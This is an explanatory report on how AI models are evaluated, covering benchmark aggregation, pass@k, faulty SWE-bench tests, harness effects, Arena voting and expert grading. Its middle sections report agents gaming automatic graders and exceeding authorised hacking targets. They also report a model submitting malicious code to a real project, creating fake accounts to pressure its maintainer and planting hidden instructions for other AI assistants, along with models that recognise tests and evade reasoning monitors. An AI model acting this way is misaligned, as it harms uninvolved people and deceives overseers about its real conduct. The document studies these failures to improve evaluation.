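Capability suites asked many different questions, mostly with short answers rather than free text, and combined the results. GLUE combined nine tests of English, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. MMLU covered 57 school, university and professional subjects, and BIG-bench collected more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors. HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, tested 30 models on the same scenarios under the same conditions. It reported seven measures for its 16 core scenarios, including accuracy, robustness, toxicity and efficiency.

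Somebody has to decide how to turn such a set of results into a ranking, and the decision can determine the winner. Take four imaginary models on three tasks:

| | Arithmetic | Law | Summaries | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 64 | 64 | 66 |
| Model C | 80 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Model D | 78 | 50 | 50 | 59 |

A has a higher mean score than B. HELM instead ranked models by their win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons on single tasks that a model wins. If A and B are the only models, B wins two of the three comparisons and ranks first. If C and D are added, A wins seven of its nine comparisons and B wins six, so A ranks first even though neither A nor B has changed. The mean doesn't depend on which other models are in the table, but it lets one large gap on arithmetic outweigh two small gaps on other tasks. Which method is fairer depends on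 what the user needs.

Averaging can also introduce weights that evaluators don't notice. Professional law supplies about 1,500 of MMLU's 14,000 test questions. It makes up 11% of the score if an evaluator averages over questions, but less than 2% if they average over subjects. Tasks also differ in the score a model would get by guessing. A score of 60% on yes-or-no questions and a score of 40% on questions with four options are both a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score, yet the first counts for much more in a plain average. BIG-bench rescaled its task scores to reduce this problem, but rescaling requires judging what counts as a low and a high score on each task.

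### From test scores to a general ability

A model that does well on all the tasks in a suite looks generally capable. Scores on different tasks tend to rise together, but this doesn't show that the tasks measure the same ability, because larger models with more training improve at nearly everything.

Psychologists check whether a test has convergent validity, meaning that its scores correlate with those of other tests of the same quality, and discriminant validity, meaning that they correlate less with scores on tests of different qualities. If a reasoning benchmark's scores correlate as strongly with scores on a trivia quiz as with those on other reasoning benchmarks, it may only be measuring how much training a model has had. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Benchmark designers seem to seldom run both. In *Measuring what Matters*, the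 largest review of benchmark validity, only 35.2% of the articles reviewed compared their benchmark with others on similar phenomena.

The review team, led by researchers at Oxford, started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini removed the off-topic ones. It had an F1 score of 84% on 50 papers that people had also screened. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522, kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

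| What the article does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Uses tasks constructed for the test, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Scores by exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Uses an AI judge, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing models | 16.0% |
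| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 53.4% |

Of the articles that gave a definition, 47.8% defined something whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness, so only about four in ten of all the articles had a widely agreed definition of what they were measuring. The choice of items was also weak, with 12.3% of the benchmarks relying entirely on data that happened to be easy to get and another 27.0% relying on it in part. One example in the review is AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score would not predict how well the model copes with larger ones.

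Experts made these classifications, and they didn't always agree. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most quoted ones. I don't expect those to be systematically better, but the review provides no evidence either way.

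The review uses GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, to show what a fairly good benchmark can leave unclear. GSM8K's creators describe the problems as useful for probing informal reasoning, but solving one takes reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic, and a single score mixes all three. Two models could both score 80%, one because it misreads questions and the other because it makes arithmetic errors. The review concludes that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but that a claim about logical reasoning needs more support. It suggests measuring the skills separately, for instance by marking how much of each skill every problem requires.

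### Grading by outcome

Programming tasks avoided the wording problem, because an evaluator can run a program to see whether it works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model receives the start of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest. The answer counts as correct only if the function passes every test. Generated code may do damage, so the researchers ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the access to the host computer and network that the test needs.

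They also checked whether BLEU could tell working programs from broken ones. For each problem, they compared the BLEU scores of working and broken programs, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. Broken programs often scored higher than working ones. Two programs can do the same thing with hardly a line in common, and one wrong symbol can break a program that is otherwise identical to a working one.

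Because models write something different each time, Chen and colleagues reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. The evaluator makes n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the c attempts that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass:

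- For k = 1, C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) = 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30.
- For k = 5, C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 21/252, so pass@5 is about 0.92.

The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate straight into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low a score on average. With the observed rate of 0.3 and k = 5, for example, the formula gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. The observed rate is sometimes higher than the true rate and sometimes lower, and because (1 − p)^k curves upwards, the resulting errors don't cancel out.

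The choice of k changes the score a lot. OpenAI's Codex, the model in the 2021 study, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. The second figure counts a problem as solved if any of the 100 programs passes, but somebody still has to find that program, and a user who doesn't already have tests has to choose some other way. With a version of Codex that had extra training, at least one of 100 attempts passed on 77.5% of the problems, but picking the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%. A company can also tune for a particular k. More randomness in the model's choice of words lowers the quality of a typical attempt but makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only the best of 100 counts. For a bank whose assistant gets one chance with each customer, pass@1 is the relevant score.

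SWE-bench extended outcome grading from single functions to whole software projects. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to fix the bug. As OpenAI explains, the harness then runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. The first group fails on the old code and checks whether the bug is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and checks whether the model's changes broke anything else.

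Pass-or-fail grading requires a clear standard for what counts as done, and many tasks lack one. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* calls pass@k unsuitable even for writing code comments, since many different comments would be acceptable.

### How the harness and repeated runs change a score

An agent works in a loop. The harness passes the model a task, the model outputs an action such as opening a file, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. Small differences in the loop add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of 50-step tasks if any mistake makes it fail. If a better harness gives clearer error messages that let the agent recover from half its mistakes, the same model finishes 78%.

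Such differences affect published scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which lists results on a checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks, reports that Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness, the software around the model, in February 2026. A difference between a January score and a March score may therefore be partly due to the harness. Epoch AI also runs only the 484 tasks that work reliably on its computers. A model that solved 400 tasks, all of them among those 484, would score 80% on the full set but 82.6% on the shorter one.

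Access to tools also affects a model's score. The model in the GSM8K paper had a calculator, and *Measuring what Matters* recommends building such a tool into the benchmark so that scores don't depend on whether a tester provided one.

Time and length limits affect agents more than they affect exam-style tests. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, in about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% in about 75 minutes. A harness that stopped every run after an hour would probably lower Sol's score but leave most of Astra's intact. OpenAI also updated its own harness, Codex, at the same time, and says that tasks on another benchmark now finish 1.9 times as fast. Because the model and the harness both changed, the speedup can't be credited to either alone.

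Running each task several times reduces the noise from a model's random choices, but it can't make up for having few tasks. If task i has a true success rate pᵢ, and the evaluator runs each of n tasks m times, the variance of the average score is

Var(pᵢ) / n + mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / (n × m)

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and an agent completes half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. With one run per task, the standard error of its average score is 4.9 percentage points. Five runs per task reduce it to 3.5, but more runs can't reduce it below 3.0, because the remaining error comes from which tasks were chosen for the benchmark. Long agent tasks are expensive to run, so this suggests spending money on new tasks before repeat runs, unless the goal is to measure how consistent the agent is.

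### Tests that reject good work or accept bad work

Automatic tests were usually written for another purpose. Developers wrote the SWE-bench tests to check their own fixes, so the tests sometimes check details that nobody could guess from the bug report. OpenAI tried to remove such cases in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified.

Two years later, OpenAI did another review, this time of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions that were implemented differently. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentions, so a solution that uses another name fails before any test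 runs. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests check all three fixes from the original repair.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for a strong model, where faulty tasks are likely to be concentrated. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If an agent that had not memorized the original repairs failed all 82 and solved everything else, it would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before, so faulty tests accounted for a good part of the remaining gap. Faulty tests also reward contamination, because a model that remembers the original repair has details that the task description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests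 required and that appeared in the project's later release notes.

OpenAI's audit started from failures, so it could not reveal how often the tests accept wrong work. That is the harder mistake to notice, and it is easy to make. One of the HumanEval problems asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, counting from zero. The description gives three examples:

| List | Correct result | Sum of all numbers in even positions |
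|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 7, 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 30, 13, 24, 321 | 0 | 54 |

A program that forgets to check whether a number is odd passes the first two tests and fails only the third. A test-writer could easily have stopped at two and missed the error. Even a full set of tests checks only what the program returns. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists security, maintainability, readability and efficiency among the qualities that such scores leave out, and a project's maintainers may reject code that passes every test.

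### Passing the test without doing the task

A program that returned 12, 9 and 0 for those three lists, and nothing sensible for any other, would also pass all three tests. A model that only writes a function can do little more than guess at the tests, but an agent may be able to edit them, find the solution in the project's history, or interfere with the script that computes the score. It can do this without intending to cheat in any human sense, because developers train models on tasks with automatic scoring, and this training strengthens whatever raises the score.

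After an incident that involved the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether agents stay within the target they are authorised to attack. It chose some very hard hacking exercises, in which the agent proves success by handing in a secret string, and planted a second string in the harness around the exercise. An agent that took the second string had gone beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in production, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging for this test, but an update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

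The shortcuts can also affect people and systems outside the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise, created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. The Record contrasts this with behaviour that METR, another evaluation organisation, had documented, which targeted automated graders rather than people.

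If the attack had delivered the secret string, a scoring rule that checked only for the string would have recorded a success, even though the method was unacceptable. Outcome-based grading therefore also needs rules about what the agent may do along the way, and a person or program has to read the record of its actions to apply them.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to find out how common such attacks are. Nothing the models did could reach the real internet. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in at most 1% of runs, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did.

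The two zeros mean different things. When Opus 5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, such as a registration form it could not get past. The attack rate alone would not reveal that a more capable model with GPT-5.5's habits might attack more often. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because the harness often left the model without room for its working text before the exercise ended.

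The same study shows why evaluators can't replace such tests with questions: a model can say that an attack would cause harm and still carry it out. The researchers took Mythos 5's record from the real incident, just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools, or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause harm. For some of them, the mismatch between answers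 and actions depended on how the question was worded.

### Models that recognise a test

All these results assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in use, which has become harder to rely on. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested, and told the researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Earlier AISI work by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separates how readily a model raises the possibility of a test unprompted from how well it can tell a test from real use when it tries. The two can differ widely. In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked afterwards what the exercise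 was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test.

A model that can tell when it is being tested may look safer than it is. Suppose two models both do something forbidden in 10% of real tasks, but never when they suspect a test. If the older model suspects a test in 5% of test runs and the newer one in 80%, the older one will do the forbidden thing in 9.5% of test runs and the newer one in 2%. This looks like a large improvement, although the two models behave identically in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less but also suspected a test far more often, so they say they can't confidently attribute the decline to better conduct.

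A model may also attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and expects nobody to be hurt, even if it doesn't think its conduct is being tested. The test then overstates how likely the model is to attack in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, against 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. It was right, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. The researchers left Astra out of their replay of the July incident for this reason, though they point out that attacking outsiders violated its instructions even in a simulation.

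Most measurements of whether a model knows it is being tested rely on what it writes in its reasoning, but a model could adjust its behaviour without writing anything down. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes silently, and that it is safest to assume future versions will always know they are being tested. This goes further than the published figures, but an evaluator who has to approve a release can hardly rule it out.

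AISI is working on more realistic tests in response. But realism can be risky, because the most realistic hacking exercise has a real internet connection. Models also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. In four earlier incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured harness had connected it to the open internet.

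The maintainer in the July incident was a real person, but Mythos 5 described them as a persona in the exercise. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 were arguments that the target was simulated. They therefore advise evaluators to treat forbidden behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model wrote in its reasoning that nothing was real.

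## Ranking models by human votes

Answer keys and automatic checks require someone to decide in advance what counts as a good answer, while human voting leaves that decision to the people who ask the questions. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena, and then Arena in 2026. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million total votes.

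### How votes become ratings

A visitor types any prompt. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, and then votes for one of the answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals which models they were.

Each vote is a pairwise comparison, a verdict on which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which gives each AI model a rating R and assumes that A's chance of beating B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

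P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

The 10 and the 400 come from Elo, the rating system for chess, and only set the scale. If A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400, then 10^(−100/400) is 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is 0.64. So a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes that pick a winner.

| Lead in points | Predicted share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 64% |
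| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. The best ratings put A 100 points above B and B 100 above C, which predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two. If voters do compare them and A wins only 64 of 100, perhaps because C is better at the kind of request that A handles worst, no set of ratings fits all three results. The best compromise puts A 67 points above B and B 67 above C, which predicts that A would win 60% of votes against B and 68% against C.

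Chatbot Arena at first used the Elo system, which adjusts both models' ratings after every vote. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a rival platform, points out that this makes the ratings depend on the order of the votes. Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for a chess player who is improving but not for a model that stays the same.

### What a rating leaves out

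A rating of 1,500 means nothing by itself, because adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A 100-point lead may mean that one model is slightly better on most prompts or much better on a few, and it doesn't show whether either model is good. Ties are also ambiguous, since Arena notes that they can come from two strong answers or two weak ones.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows that voters can become less satisfied with models even when the models' relative ratings hold steady. It analyzes 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters, identified by network address,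 also became harsher, so new voters can't fully explain the increase. Harder prompts might be part of the explanation, because the analysis could control for language and difficulty labels but the data included no prompt text. The stronger model's share of decisive votes, however, showed no trend in 2024.

The average model on the site in August 2024 would score an estimated 78% against the average model of May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

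Ratings also give little information about models that are close together. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the rankings, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the week of 16 November with 1527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1501. With that 26-point lead, Gemini would be expected to win 54% of decisive votes between the two, and the margins of error are 10 points for Gemini and 4 for Claude. Claude Fable 5.2 was level with the much older Claude Opus 4.6 on this general ranking, but came first on a separate one for building web pages. Everyday chat prompts may now be too easy to show differences between the best models, which would be a form of saturation that new prompts don't fix.

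### What votes added

Votes can score answers to requests that have no answer key, because the person who asked for a holiday plan can say which one they prefer. Their choice is also closer to what users want than an evaluator's guess. Visitors write new prompts every day, so developers can't know the test prompts in advance, although they can learn from past prompts what visitors tend to ask.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analysed the site's first 240,000 votes and found that the prompts were varied enough to tell models apart, and that the votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But most visitors vote on an answer before they have used it, so they may prefer a confident travel plan without noticing that it includes a museum on a day it is closed.

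### Length, format and tone

Voters tend to prefer long answers with plenty of formatting. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, measured this in *Does style matter?* (2024) by adding style to the Bradley–Terry calculation. The method, called style control, treats a difference in style almost like another player with its own rating. The style features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, so 520 words against 500 counts as a tiny difference (0.02) and 40 against 20 as a large one (0.33).

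Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS normalised the features so the coefficients are comparable. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gets about 56% of the votes when the models are otherwise equal. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

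Taking style into account moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The correction may be too large. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and often better, and the calculation will attribute some of that quality to length. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that separating the effects of length and quality would take randomised trials. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

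Developers can exploit these tastes. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it had released for download. The platform later said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Style control can remove an advantage from length or bold text, but not one from a trait nobody has thought to measure, such as flattery.

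### Errors that voters miss

A voter who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If its reviewers were also choosing between two answers, that rate is about what random voting would produce and is hard to reconcile with the good agreement that Chiang and colleagues found. Surge AI sells human evaluation of AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters do poor work.

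In July 2026, Arena itself published the largest check, an audit of more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 battles, its word for comparisons between two models. A program extracts each claim that someone could verify on the web, then AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that the claim is true. The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins on factuality.

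In the general chat ranking, 87% of claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would include a false one. Errors probably cluster on hard questions, which would make the real share lower.

Factuality and popularity had only a weak positive correlation across models, and Arena calls them "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level. Some voters may have noticed the errors and still found the answer more useful, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that they missed them. The audit also depends on AI agents getting the facts right.

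Ranking models by factuality alone would work poorly. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one, so a model that refused every request would never lose. Arena therefore offers an optional ranking that weights factuality at 25% and human votes at 75%.

### Who votes

Arena's voters are whoever chooses to visit, and the site doesn't select them to match any population. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tested whether that matters in a study called HUMAINE, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work at Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research, and recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics.

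Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. They then picked the better model, or a tie, overall and on each of four qualities. Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models with a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties and estimates an adjustment for each group. They weighted the results to match the census.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The rest of the ranking varied most with voters' age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among Americans, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first with those aged 18 to 34 and fifth with those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second and tenth with the same age groups.

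Some of this movement is chance, because each group supplied only roughly 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model. But the ethnic and political groups supplied numbers of comparisons in the same range, and their rankings moved only about half as much, so at least part of the age effect is probably real. A site whose visitors are mostly young could therefore rank models differently than older users would. HUMAINE doesn't show how far off Arena's own ranking is, and its paid online participants from two countries don't represent all users either.

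The study also shows that votes can't measure some qualities well. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. When people choose their own topics, most conversations probably never test a model's safety, so voters have nothing to compare.

### Private testing and unequal access to data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the most serious challenge to the platform's fairness in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

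"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, found that some developers could test many unreleased versions of a model under false names, see the ratings, and publish only the rating of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic labs.

Choosing the highest of several ratings inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If a developer tests 27 identical versions and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly what a few thousand votes give, the highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average. If the versions' true ratings instead have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest rating will be about 40 points above the average, and nearly all of that lead will be real.

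This distinction explains much of the argument that followed. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from 10 versions. In its reply, Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. But *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, simulates identical submissions, which leaves out real differences between versions. Arena argues that choosing a version that is really better is a benefit. That is reasonable if "better" means better for users in general, but less so if it means better suited to the tastes of Arena's voters.

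Singh and colleagues also ran a live test, in which two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that this gap is noise because the margins of error overlap, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Willison criticised Arena's first public response for not addressing this selective publication.

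Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the site's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days one model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and officially listed only 47 as retired.

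Arena disputed an estimate that open models accounted for only 8.8% of battles and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The two sides defined "open" differently. The paper counts fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones, and the two together come to 38.6%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the ratings, but developers whose models are shown less often still receive less data to train on.

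Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data to test how much the data helps. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 prompts taken from the site. Performance on other tasks improved little, which suggests that the model had learned what Arena's visitors ask for and like, rather than becoming more capable. Arena replied that an AI judge, not people, scores ArenaHard, so the result is weaker evidence about live votes.

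### Arena and its rivals now

Arena has adopted some of the paper's recommendations. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site keeps a public list of retired models. If a developer tested a model privately, the model's rating stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. New votes remove the part of the rating that was due to luck, but not the part gained by choosing the version voters liked best. Developers can still test several versions, withdraw them and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three versions at a time.

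The platform is now also a business, and its customers include developers. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) reports that its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months. Arena therefore has a reason to protect its reputation for accuracy, but also to keep large developers happy.

Arena now offers more than votes on single answers. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a mode for agents that carry out longer tasks, added in June, and an index of unauthorised or deceptive actions by agents, added in October. Since July, Arena has also given new models provisional ratings from an AI judge it trained to imitate its voters.

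Several rivals collect votes differently. Design Arena has 23 separate rankings by blind vote for things such as websites, games and 3D models, and Rozier's *Web design* (2026) reproduces its results. On SEAL Showdown, from the data company Scale AI, people compare answers during their ordinary chats. The site then suggests that they continue with the model they preferred, so a careless vote could leave them with a worse assistant. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), the ratings adjust for length, formatting and loading time, since people may prefer an answer partly because it arrived sooner.

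Inclusion Arena collects votes inside ordinary apps that have an AI assistant, rather than on a separate testing site. The system occasionally sends a user's latest message to several models and asks which reply they prefer. It converts each choice into pairwise comparisons and fits Bradley–Terry ratings to them. By July 2025, Wang and colleagues had 501,003 usable comparisons from two apps. It is harder to flood the system with fake votes because users have to register and can't tell when a comparison will appear.

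It also makes fewer comparisons in which the winner is easy to predict. A new model first faces one from the middle of the ranking, then one from the middle of the upper or lower half, depending on the result, and so on. Placing it among 49 models this way takes about six rounds. After that, it mostly faces models with similar ratings. Under Bradley–Terry, the information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first model wins, so a vote between equally rated models provides about three times as much information as one between models 400 points apart.

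The people voting on Inclusion Arena had their own reasons for asking their questions, which may not be true of visitors who come to test chatbots. But the ranking reflects what the users of two apps wanted, so a bank or hospital would need votes from its own users. Those votes would still show only which reply people preferred when they read it, not whether it solved their problem.

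## Testing AI on real work and with real users

Researchers use three kinds of study to find out whether AI is useful in practice. In one, experts grade finished work, such as a floor plan or a spreadsheet. In another, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, then compare the results with and without it. In the third, they analyze records from workplaces that have adopted AI.

Expert grading can show that a system produces work a professional would accept, but not that people get more done by using it. A randomised trial can show whether they do, at least for the people and tasks in the trial. Workplace records cover more people for longer, but they leave more doubt about whether AI caused any change in output.

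### Experts grading finished work

For GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals to turn their own past work into tasks for AI models. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

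Another expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks the model's work against the professional's, without being told which is which. Each model attempted 220 of the tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with its work ranked better than or equal to the professional's in 47.6% of the comparisons.

That figure counts ties in the model's favour, so it makes the model look closer to parity than it is. If two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win or tie 55% of them. The verdicts are also noisy, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time, and the grading was not perfectly blind. Grok's answers, for instance, sometimes included its name. Patwardhan and colleagues also raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points by prompting it to check its files carefully before submitting them.

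GDPval also puts everything the model needs into the request. In most jobs, part of the work is finding out what the client or manager wants, and the models did worse when the researchers left out some of the context.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole freelance projects instead, including architecture, product design, video and game development. Most of its 240 projects are samples of past work bought from freelancers. Each has a brief, the input files and the finished product. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100.

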